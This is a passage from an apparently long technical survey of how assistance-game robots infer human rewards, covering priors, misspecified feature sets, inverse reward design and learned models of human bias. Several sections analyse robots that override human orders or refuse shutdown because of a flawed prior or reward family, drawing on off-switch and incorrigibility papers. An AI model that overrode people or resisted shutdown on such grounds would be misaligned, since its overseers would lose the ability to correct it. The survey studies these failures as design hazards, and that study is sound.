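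Choi and Kim also measured how much the right prior helps. They drew the rewards in simulated grids from a known Gaussian distribution, then inferred them using either that distribution or a uniform one as the prior. In all six settings, the correct prior reduced the error in the inferred rewards by a factor of more than five. The value lost by acting on those rewards fell in five of the six, usually by a smaller factor.

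The designer must also decide how the robot uses the posterior to choose an action. In another of Choi and Kim's examples, an agent moves along a chain of five states with a large reward at the far end, and always heads for it. With a uniform prior, a robot that optimizes the posterior mean turns back in the first two states, while one that optimizes the most probable reward function acts as the agent did. Choi and Kim take this as a reason to avoid the mean. But if the prior and the human model are right, acting on the mean yields the most reward on average, even though it does badly for this agent.

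### Which errors disappear with more evidence

The person's actions soon correct a bad prior if they distinguish between the candidates. In the two-candidate game, each move by a person with θ = 0.9 adds 0.77 on average to the log odds of the true value. Even if the robot initially gives 0.9 a probability of one in a million, it will typically switch to paperclips after about 18 moves.

The robot cannot learn which candidate reward function is correct from actions that are equally probable under all of them. Suppose the robot can also make drawing pins, but the person's machine cannot. The person's choices between paperclips and staples do not depend on the value of a drawing pin, so if the prior treats that value as independent of θ, the robot's belief about it will not change, however many choices it observes.

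An error in the prior can also cause harm before the robot has enough evidence to correct it. In the paperclip game, the robot learns nothing more about θ once it takes over, so it never corrects any remaining error. A single action may be too little evidence even if the person never makes mistakes, as the inference ceiling showed. A robot also cannot always finish learning before it acts. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn their taste in wall paint before it would bake a cake. They propose that the robot start its task but pause before a step that would rule out something the person may turn out to want.

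The prior also influences whether the robot lets a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell shows that uncertainty about the person's utility gives the robot an incentive to seek supervision. In the earlier off-switch game, a good plan and a bad one were equally likely. Suppose instead that the robot gives a probability p of at least one half to the plan being worth +1 rather than −1. Going ahead is worth 2p − 1 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting for that decision is worth p − e. Waiting is therefore better only if 1 − p is greater than e, which means the robot thinks its plan is more likely to be bad than the person is to decide wrongly. A robot with p = 0.99 would go ahead without waiting for someone who errs 2 per cent of the time, even if its confidence came entirely from a bad prior.

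### A stated reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward function, and a robot can use it as evidence about what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward function works well when she tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but she never thinks about lava, which the robot later encounters.

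Their method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward function that produces good behaviour on her test maps:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned on the test maps by following the stated one)

Here β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. There was no lava on the test maps, so the right-hand side is the same however harmful or valuable lava is. The robot should therefore ignore whatever number Alice's reward function gives lava and rely on its prior.

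A robot that is uncertain whether lava is harmful may still cross it. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves 2 points, and the prior assigns equal probability to the lava subtracting 10 points and adding 10. The expected effect of the lava is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. It goes around only if the prior probability of harm is above 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore changed the planning rule. Their robot samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no sensor category for lava. However, it avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every measured feature leaves the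 expected-reward plan unchanged but can change which route looks safest. The reference point that worked best was what the robot had experienced on the test maps, though the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The method requires the designer to make other assumptions instead. The robot must know which environments Alice had in mind, and her mistakes must be random rather than systematic. The method still needs a prior over true rewards, as does *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on it.

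### Sources that disagree

A robot may have several sources of information about the same person. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one of the robot's models of her is wrong, and the robot doesn't know which.

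Bayes' rule handles conflicting sources badly. Suppose one source reports that θ is 0.9, another reports 0.1, and the robot assumes that each report's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. Starting from a uniform prior, the robot multiplies the two likelihoods and becomes confident that θ is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, even though 0.5 is four of the assumed standard deviations away from both reports.

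A robot that instead gave equal probability to 0.9 and 0.1 would also make fifty of each at first. If the person makes two paperclips, with β = 1, this robot's mean rises to 0.77 and it switches to paperclips, while the overconfident robot's mean rises only to about 0.51.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that builds such a broader distribution from two conflicting reward functions. It simulates an agent that switches between the two, then infers a single reward function that would explain the agent's behavior. Repeating this while varying the share of time given to each produces a distribution that can serve as the prior for further learning. They prove that an agent that noisily pursues any reward function in this distribution earns at least as much true reward, on average, as it would by pursuing the worse of the two originals.

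How broad the distribution should be depends on what kind of error the designer expects. In one test, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One source's reward function strongly favours cake, the other's strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If at least one source is right about what to cook, the robot should make dough, which can become either cake or toast. If each source may be wrong about individual foods, the person may want neither, and the robot should save the flour for pasta. The robot makes dough under the basic method and saves the flour under a variant that allows for separate errors. The designer cannot choose between the methods from the two reward functions alone, because they are the same in both cases.

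### Priors learned from other tasks

People can often guess what a stranger wants from one or two actions because they have seen many other people do similar things. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot similar experience by training a neural network on demonstrations of many tasks. The training sought initial weights that would need only a few small adjustments to produce a good reward function for a new task. Keeping the weights close to these initial values works roughly like a Gaussian prior centred on them, although the comparison is loose for a deep network.

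They tested the method in simulated houses, where the robot had to find an object or carry it to another room. After five demonstrations of a new task, it succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for a network that learned each task from scratch. In houses it had never seen, the figures were 82.6 and 76.5 per cent. A network trained on all the earlier tasks at once and then adjusted to the new one succeeded 60.8 per cent of the time in the first test and 73.3 per cent in the second, so a poorly learned prior was worse than starting from scratch. In a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations, which is consistent with the prior mattering less when there is more evidence.

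Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks and that the demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model. Learning the prior doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, because the robot needs such a model of the human to learn from the earlier demonstrations.

Even a perfectly learned prior can serve people with unusual preferences badly. Suppose the paperclip robot has learned, correctly, that nine people in ten have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0.9. With β = 1, no single first move can outweigh this prior, so the robot makes ninety staples for everyone. Its output is worth 73.8 points on average, but only 9 to the people who want paperclips. A robot that starts with even odds averages 63.8 points for each group.

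## The set of reward functions the robot can consider

The robot's prior assigns probability only to the reward functions in Θ, so no evidence can make the robot infer one outside that set.

### Lists of features

Designers usually build Θ from a list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or an action. The reward is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₙφₙ(s, a)

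The designer chooses the features φ, and the robot learns the weights θ. In the paperclip game, the features are the numbers of paperclips and staples, and the two weights add up to 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses three features for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The features measure how fast the arm moves, how far it is from the table and how close it comes to a laptop.

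With only three weights to learn, for speed, table and laptop, the robot needs few demonstrations. The person may also want the cup kept upright or away from their clothes, but no values of these weights can represent either preference. Bobu and colleagues compare a feature list to the first few terms of an infinite series that could represent any preference. The designer decides where to cut the series off. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most earlier research on assistance games allowed for only a small number of possible reward functions.

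### A cost the robot cannot represent

Suppose that every item in the paperclip game also costs the person 1 point, and that the robot has a fourth option, which is to make nothing. The designer did not think of costs, so Θ still contains only values of θ between 0 and 1. For a person with θ = 0.9, the robot's options are worth:

| Robot makes | Value without the cost | True value |
|---|---|---|
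| 90 paperclips | 81 | −9 |
| 50 of each | 50 | −50 |
| 90 staples | 9 | −81 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A robot that has learned θ perfectly but doesn't know about the cost makes ninety paperclips. It expects to earn 81 points, but the person loses 9. Once the cost is counted, making nothing is best for every θ from 0 to 1, so a robot that knew about the cost would not need to learn θ.

The person's behaviour does not reveal the problem. Each of their three moves makes two items, so the cost lowers the value of every move by 2 points and leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, the person makes two paperclips 61 per cent of the time with or without the cost. The robot's model therefore predicts the probability of each move exactly, and further observation only makes the robot more certain that it should make paperclips.

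### Certainty without the truth

Now suppose the person can also choose to make nothing. The cost then affects their choices, because making nothing is the only way to avoid it. A robot that assumes β = 1 and considers only reward functions without the cost has to explain these choices with some value of θ. With unlimited data, its estimate of θ converges to about 0.74.

| Person's move | How often they choose it | Prediction at θ = 0.74 |
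|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 10% |
| Two paperclips | 35% | 45% |
| One of each | 16% | 28% |
| Two staples | 7% | 17% |

The predictions are poor, but every other θ predicts worse. After 1,000 moves, the robot's posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the robot appears to have learned the person's goal precisely, but it still makes ninety paperclips. A narrow posterior shows only that one candidate predicts better than the others.

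Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a learner's posterior ends up confined to a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, even if the learner's model is wrong. This set contains the candidates that predict the data best, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model is right, the only such candidate is the true value. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes that for many well-behaved distributions there is only one such candidate even when the model is wrong.

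When several reward functions tie for the best fit to the person's choices, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose a robot considers only θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, and the truth is 0.5. With β = 1 and the original three moves, the person chooses each move a third of the time. Choosing two paperclips multiplies the robot's odds in favour of 0.9 by 4.95, choosing two staples divides them by 4.95, and choosing one of each leaves them unchanged. The odds therefore follow a random walk and can move far in either direction. After 100 moves, there is about a 58 per cent chance that the robot is more than 99.9 per cent sure of one of the two wrong values.

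The best-fitting candidate also depends on the situations in which the robot observes the person. For someone with θ = 0.9 and a dislike of costs, the best fit is θ = 0.9 if they have three moves and θ = 0.74 if they have four. In an assistance game, the robot's actions help determine those situations. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners who influence their data in this way. It finds that their beliefs concentrate on the models closest to the truth given the actions they have taken so far, so a change in their actions can change which model is closest.

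### Too few features and too many

Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters have to decide whether to include it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the consequences in a simulation where a person gives a robot orders and the robot may carry them out or do something else. At each step there were ten actions, each with random values for ten features, and the person's true weights were also random. The person chose orders by the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5. (The paper writes this as 2, because it divides by β.)

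A robot with the right features that acts on its posterior mean earns at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, since it learns to correct the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong number of features. Hadfield-Menell shows the results for robots with between one and twenty features, where the true number was ten. Robots with irrelevant extra features learned more slowly. After ten steps they still followed mistaken orders that a better-informed robot would have corrected, but by step 100 this loss had disappeared. Robots with missing features overrode good orders from the beginning and never stopped, and some would have earned more reward by obeying every order.

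This is partly because a robot that sees only one feature can regard just two of the ten actions as best, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. It will never carry out an order to do any of the other eight, whatever it learns about the feature's weight. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot acting on an estimate of θ never follows an order unless some θ in its set would make that order optimal.

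If the person sees what is happening and orders the paperclip robot to make nothing, the robot will refuse, because for every θ in its set some other option is worth at least 50 points. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes other cases where errors in the family of reward functions remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on something smaller, such as one small module that somebody has checked, rather than on the whole prior and reward family being right.

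Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. This is sound advice if the extra features are irrelevant, because the robot can learn to give them no weight. Adding a relevant feature is riskier when others are still missing. Hadfield-Menell compares this to work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on contracts that can reward only some of what an employer wants. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better.

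### Optimising an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm can result when a robot's objective leaves out some of what a person cares about. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, and the robot's objective, the proxy, includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing all of them at once.

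One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two attributes at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four attributes equal 5 and it reaches 20. The proxy is still improving, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Someone who checked on the system early would have seen the proxy and the true utility rising together.

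Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives conditions under which any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. An unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility, given some technical assumptions.

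The theorem is about a robot with a fixed objective, but a robot in an assistance game is in much the same position once its posterior has settled on one θ from an incomplete list. The amount of harm then depends on how far the robot can pursue its objective. In the paperclip example, the person loses a tenth of a point per paperclip, and the robot can make at most ninety, so the total loss is at most 9 points.

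Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unlisted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard, because the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has told it about. The second is for the person to replace the proxy regularly with one that covers whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Combining the two leads to the best outcome, even with only two attributes in the proxy at a time. But the person has to know which attributes currently matter most and least, and the robot has to let the person change its objective.

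### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot might be able to tell from the person's behaviour that Θ is missing something. Milli and colleagues suggest testing for this with the first few orders. The robot obeys each order and finds the feature weights that best explain that order alone. If the features are adequate, those weights should nearly always make the order the best action. If they often don't, the robot concludes that it lacks features and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features earned more reward than they did without the test, and robots with enough features did as well as before.

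However, the test can miss small gaps in the robot's set of features. With nine or more features, each of ten randomly generated actions is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacked only one of the ten real features would pass.

Bobu and colleagues instead use the rationality parameter β, which their robot learns together with θ. If some θ explains what the person did, β will be high for that θ. If β is low for every θ, the person's behaviour looks close to random whatever they are assumed to want, and the robot treats this as a sign that its set of reward functions leaves out something the person cares about. To make the values of β comparable, Bobu and colleagues consider only weights of the same overall size.

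Twelve people were asked to guide the robot arm by hand while it carried the cup. When the task was to keep away from the laptop, which was on the feature list, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which was not on the list, β was low for every set of weights.

Physical corrections require a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If someone pushes the arm mostly sideways and it also drops slightly towards the table, a much gentler downward push would have lowered it just as far. The robot infers that the person was probably trying to correct something else, so it learns little from the push.

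Another 12 people tested this method by correcting the robot in four household tasks. In two of the tasks, they had to correct something missing from the robot's list, and the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that took every push at face value. In the other two, the methods did about equally well. Participants' ratings of the two methods differed significantly on whether the robot had changed things it should have left alone, but not on whether it had completed the task or understood them. This makes sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning something wrong from a correction but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

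### When a poor fit is misleading

β can also be low when the robot already has the relevant feature. In another of Bobu and colleagues' tests, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best demonstration was to push the cup down at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot needed all 12 demonstrations, rather than just one, to tell what they wanted.

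The opposite error occurs when an unlisted feature is correlated with a listed one. When people started from a different position, some of the routes that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that people who took those routes were protecting the laptop. The cost in the original paperclip game is even harder to detect, because the person's three moves fit θ = 0.9 and β = 1 perfectly.

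Even when the fit is poor, the robot does not know why. In the earlier example of the person who dislikes costs and can choose to make nothing, if the robot learns β as well as θ, its estimate of β falls from 1 to about 0.15, which is a clear warning. More data could rule out every positive β, since the person makes nothing 43 per cent of the time and no positive β predicts more than 25 per cent, but it could not show whether a feature is missing or the person is erratic in some other way. Someone else might have θ = 0.9 and not mind the cost, but get distracted and make nothing on 37 per cent of their turns. The two people would choose every move with exactly the same frequency, yet the robot should make nothing for the first and ninety paperclips for the second.

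When the robot detects a poor fit, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask if it is working closely with someone, or ignore the correction and carry on. Milli and colleagues' robot would obey. If the person has just ordered the paperclip robot to make nothing, obeying saves them 9 points compared with ignoring the order. But a robot that always obeys also carries out the mistakes of the distracted person, who misses out on 81 points. Asking is safer than obeying or ignoring the person if they are available and know what is missing.

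### Widening the set

If the person answers that items cost money, the designer can add a feature for the number of items made, with an unknown cost c for each. Θ then contains the true reward function, but the robot still has to learn c. If it sees only the original three moves, every value of c predicts the same behaviour, so its belief about c never changes. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, it would use the average cost of 0.5 and go on making ninety paperclips. The person's choices reveal c only if some of their moves make different numbers of items. If making nothing is also an option, then with β = 1 they choose it e^(2c−1) times as often as making one of each. The person in the table chooses it about 2.7 times as often, which gives c = 1 if they are not simply distracted.

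A designer can train a neural network to compute the reward directly from a description of the situation, such as a camera image, instead of listing features by hand. The network can represent features that nobody thought to name, but it cannot take account of anything missing from that input. Its flexibility may also make mistakes harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that explains each action fairly well, so the robot may need far more evidence to find that no hypothesis explains all of them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that even a model with infinitely many parameters can still exclude the truth, in which case the posterior again gathers around the closest alternatives.

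Larger sets also require more computation. If a program tries ten values for each weight, three features give 1,000 combinations and ten features give ten billion. The running time of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning algorithms grows polynomially with the number of possible preferences, so they are efficient for a few thousand but far too slow for the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues could use a set that large because houses have a regular structure, so seeing part of one reveals a lot about the rest.

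The standard game also restricts Θ by requiring θ to stay the same throughout. Suppose a person has θ = 0.9 for twenty moves and then changes to 0.1. A robot that considers only these two values, and assumes that θ never changes, will typically need about twenty more moves to return to even odds between them. The designer could let each hypothesis be a sequence of values, but even with two values and ten rounds there are 1,024 sequences.

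*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops both the fixed θ and the fixed list. In its open-universe assistance game, the person has a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. Someone planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later add that it must be dairy-free. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some the person has not mentioned, and removes those that no longer seem likely. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the sets that win most often guide the assistant's next action.

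Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping, household robotics and programming, using language models to simulate the users and judge most of the results. In each area, at least one version matched or beat assistants that worked only from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models may be especially useful for finding goals that behaviour does not reveal. For instance, a model might suggest that materials cost money even though the person's three moves don't indicate it.

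The robot can choose a goal only if something has proposed it. Ma and colleagues tested this step separately with 30 multiple-choice questions, treating possible answers as goals. When the candidates were certain to include the right answer, the pairwise method ranked it first every time. When a language model generated the candidates, the method was right 33 per cent of the time, about the same as a model that answered the question directly. Questions with one right answer are an imperfect stand-in for what people want, but the gap suggests that finding the right candidates is harder than choosing among them.

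The designer also decides how goals combine into a reward. Ma and colleagues use the number of goals satisfied as the reward, so every goal counts equally. Even if a guest is allergic to milk, a vanilla cake for 12 that contains milk scores the same as a dairy-free vanilla cake that is too small, because each meets two of the three goals.

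## Learning the model of the person from data

In the examples so far, the designer wrote down how people act on their goals. A designer could instead have a program learn this model from recordings of people. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, recordings of behaviour are not enough, so every such method adds other information or assumptions. Researchers have used tasks whose goals they already know, assumed that people are nearly rational, or supplied a fixed list of possible biases.

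### A planner that a neural network can learn

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robot should learn how a person plans. It gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A robot that treats all mistakes as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. The study is early work that tested the idea directly, using simulated people on small grids.

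They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the calculations of an ordinary planning program. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its output changes smoothly with the numbers inside it, so a program can adjust those numbers step by step until the output matches a person's behaviour. The program adjusts the planner if the rewards are known, or the rewards if the planner is known.

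The researchers tried two ways of getting past the theorem:

- **Known rewards.** They trained the planner on 7,000 policies whose reward functions they supplied, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others.
- **A nearly optimal start.** They first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies whose rewards they did not supply.

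The paperclip and staple game shows why known rewards help. Suppose an experimenter gives someone 0.9 points per paperclip and 0.1 per staple, and the person makes two paperclips. An optimal planner would do this, while an anti-optimal planner would make two staples, so the robot can rule out the anti-optimal one. If the person later makes two staples for their own use, the robot can infer that they prefer staples. But a planner that picks the best move when the experimenter sets the rewards and the worst move otherwise would also fit both observations. Shah and colleagues exclude this planner by assuming that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments.

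With the optimal start, the program begins with a planner that succeeds at its goals and makes small adjustments to it, so it is likely to settle on an explanation in which the person mostly succeeds too. The sign-reversed explanation, in which the person is trying to fail at the opposite goal, still fits the data perfectly.

### What the learned planners gained

Shah and colleagues simulated five demonstrators, each with a different bias. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, a naive one that didn't anticipate its later changes of mind and a sophisticated one that did. A myopic demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and an underconfident one underestimated it. The researchers also simulated an optimal demonstrator and a version of each of the six that chose by the Boltzmann rule, for a total of twelve.

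The score is the true reward a robot earned by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have earned. The averages for demonstrators with and without Boltzmann noise come from the paper's results for each of the twelve demonstrators.

| How the robot modelled the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
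| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network adjusted from an optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network adjusted with no optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, mostly because they coped with noise. For the six demonstrators without noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and the robot only needs to know which square that is. Learning from known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which it scored about 99, compared with about 76 for the Boltzmann assumption.

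The network also planned inaccurately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning program scored 98 and the learned networks scored between 86 and 89. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did better even though five of the six were biased. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's assumption of optimality lowered its score far more than inaccuracy lowered the network's. Better networks would plan more accurately, so this part of the result may have little relevance to current systems.

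The failure without an optimal start is more lasting, because it follows from the theorem. That network inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted actions better. When the researchers rearranged the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62 to 64 per cent for the two successful methods. Its reward score was also identical for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the planner alone accounted for their behaviour and the inferred rewards explained none of it. A designer who chose among these models by how well they predicted people's actions would therefore have picked the one that inferred their rewards least accurately.

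### Biases as unknowns on a list

A designer can also write most of the human model by hand and leave a few parameters for the robot to learn. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, do this for an assistant that helps a person with a new problem and has no earlier record of that person. The assistant mainly gives advice, such as "have you considered this museum?", and the person decides whether to take it.

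The human model has the form π(a | s, a′, θ, η), where a′ is the advice, θ is the reward parameter as before, and η describes the person's biases. The assistant starts with a prior over both and updates them together by Bayes' rule after each response. In the model, the person first picks an action by a Boltzmann rule and then compares it with the advice. The probability of switching is

P(switch from a to a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

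Here Q is the person's estimate of an action's value, which may be wrong, and β₂ measures how reliably they compare the two actions. De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times the β for the person's first choice, because judging a suggestion is easier than finding a good action alone.

The designer lists the biases. In the first test, simulated travellers chose among 100 places to visit in a day, and about half had an anchoring bias that made them refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. In the second, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make. Each manager overestimated or underestimated demand by η standard deviations, so η covered both optimism and pessimism.

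The list changes what the assistant learns from a refusal. Suppose it suggests a museum 800 metres away and the traveller says no. De Peuter and Kaski's priors give a probability of 0.3 that a traveller is interested in a given topic and 0.5 that they are anchored. For simplicity, suppose also that travellers accept every suggestion that interests them unless anchoring prevents it, and refuse all others. An assistant that ignores anchoring concludes that this traveller has no interest in museums, while one that accounts for it still assigns a probability of 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent, to the traveller being interested. If the traveller then accepts a museum 200 metres away, the second assistant can infer that they like museums and are anchored.

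In the travel task, De Peuter and Kaski found that once the person had made at least 18 choices, advice produced significantly better trips than methods that learned the person's goal and then took over. In the inventory task, managers with the assistant earned 185.5 points on average, compared with 123.7 on their own and 165.6 for the best method that took over. A program given the true rewards earned 187.6 by running the inventory itself.

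De Peuter and Kaski's assistant probably outperformed methods that take over mostly because it left the person in charge. De Peuter and Kaski report that it inferred people's goals only slightly more accurately than the other methods, and they attribute its lead largely to people's ability to ignore bad advice. Learning people's biases also helped. In the travel task, assistants that assumed everyone was anchored, or that nobody was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions. In the inventory task, assistants with fixed assumptions about optimism did worse.

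The simulated people behaved as the assistant's model allowed, except that the travellers' β varied between 1 and 4 while the assistant always assumed 2. This small mismatch did no harm. De Peuter and Kaski did not test larger errors in the human model, and they think a perfect model of real people is unlikely.

This method avoids the theorem's result because its list leaves out almost every planner, including all those that prefer worse actions. The list also determines what counts as a bias. A traveller who hates detours would refuse distant museums just as an anchored traveller would, but the reward family has no term for disliking detours. In a second version of the system, the assistant can change the itinerary, partly to get around anchoring. It would then add the distant museum for both travellers, even though one of them hates detours.

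A list can even lead a program to find biases in someone who has none. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines experiments in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown chances of reward. Psychologists often fit the choices with a model that has separate learning rates for different kinds of outcome, and find that people learn more from good news and from evidence that confirms their choices. But both biases also appear when the same model is fitted to data from a simulated agent that updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. An assistant that used this model would try to correct a mistake that the person may not be making.

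### Proposals that are hard to judge

People may turn down a good suggestion because checking it is too much work. A programmer might reject a rewrite of a whole project, even if it would improve the project, yet accept a small patch. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) describe an assistant that infers both what users want and how hard they find its proposals to judge.

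Their formula for the probability that a user accepts a proposal is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ [ΔV − ρ g(d)]))

ΔV is how much better the proposal is than the current version by the user's own standards, and d is the distance between them. The function g converts distance into difficulty, with g(d) = d² in the main experiments. The number ρ measures how much difficulty deters the user. The number κ has the same role as β, so a user with a high κ nearly always accepts when ΔV is greater than ρg(d) and refuses when it is smaller.

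Suppose four small edits are worth 1 point each, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.3. For each edit proposed separately, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.3, so the user accepts it with a probability of 67 per cent. If the assistant proposes all four at once, the distance is 4 and the term is 4 − 4.8, so the probability falls to 31 per cent. If the assistant's model had no distance term, these responses would seem contradictory, because the user would appear to like each edit but dislike the four together.

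Zhu and colleagues derive the general shape of the formula from a theory that people depart from a default response only when doing so is worth the mental effort. The theory does not specify how the default depends on distance. They describe the distance penalty as a modelling choice supported by research on mental load and people's preference for the status quo, and they expect the right measure of distance to vary between tasks.

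The designer's choice of g helps determine whether a refusal counts as evidence about the user's goals or about the effort of judging. If difficulty were proportional to distance along a single path, a user who found long steps hard to judge would respond to every forward proposal just like one who valued each step ρ points less. With d², the two users respond differently, because one large change is harder to judge than several small ones of the same total length.

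Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on ΔV and g, the user will probably reject the proposals that are most informative about ρ. For example, if ΔV = d, g = d², κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2. The most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts about 18 per cent of the time. An assistant that always tries to get its proposals accepted therefore learns more slowly how much its users can judge.

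In the main test, an assistant had five proposals to guide a simulated user along a corridor and down the correct one of four branches. When proposals were hard to judge, it succeeded 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent for a version that considered only the next response. When proposals were easier to judge, the assistant had no advantage. A version that looked two proposals ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, so planning to gain information lowered the success rate in this task. In a second task, designed so that one response would reveal the user's preference, the full method succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time and the simpler version 55.5 per cent.

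The simulated users in both tasks followed the formula exactly, and the assistant knew the formula. The results are therefore evidence about the planning method but not about whether real programmers or writers respond to proposals this way. As with anchoring, the method avoids the theorem by fixing the form of the bias in advance and requiring κ to be positive.

### Imitating players who can see the goal

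Laidlaw and colleagues based the human model for their Minecraft assistant on recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The game showed each player the goal house as a transparent blueprint, so the researchers knew what the player was trying to build. In half of the sessions the player worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player who could not see the blueprint helped. The recordings thus included some of the ways people behave when they have a helper, though the helper was human.

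The goals came from another group of people, who had been asked in an earlier project to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of these houses to fit a space of nine by eight by eight blocks and set some aside for testing.

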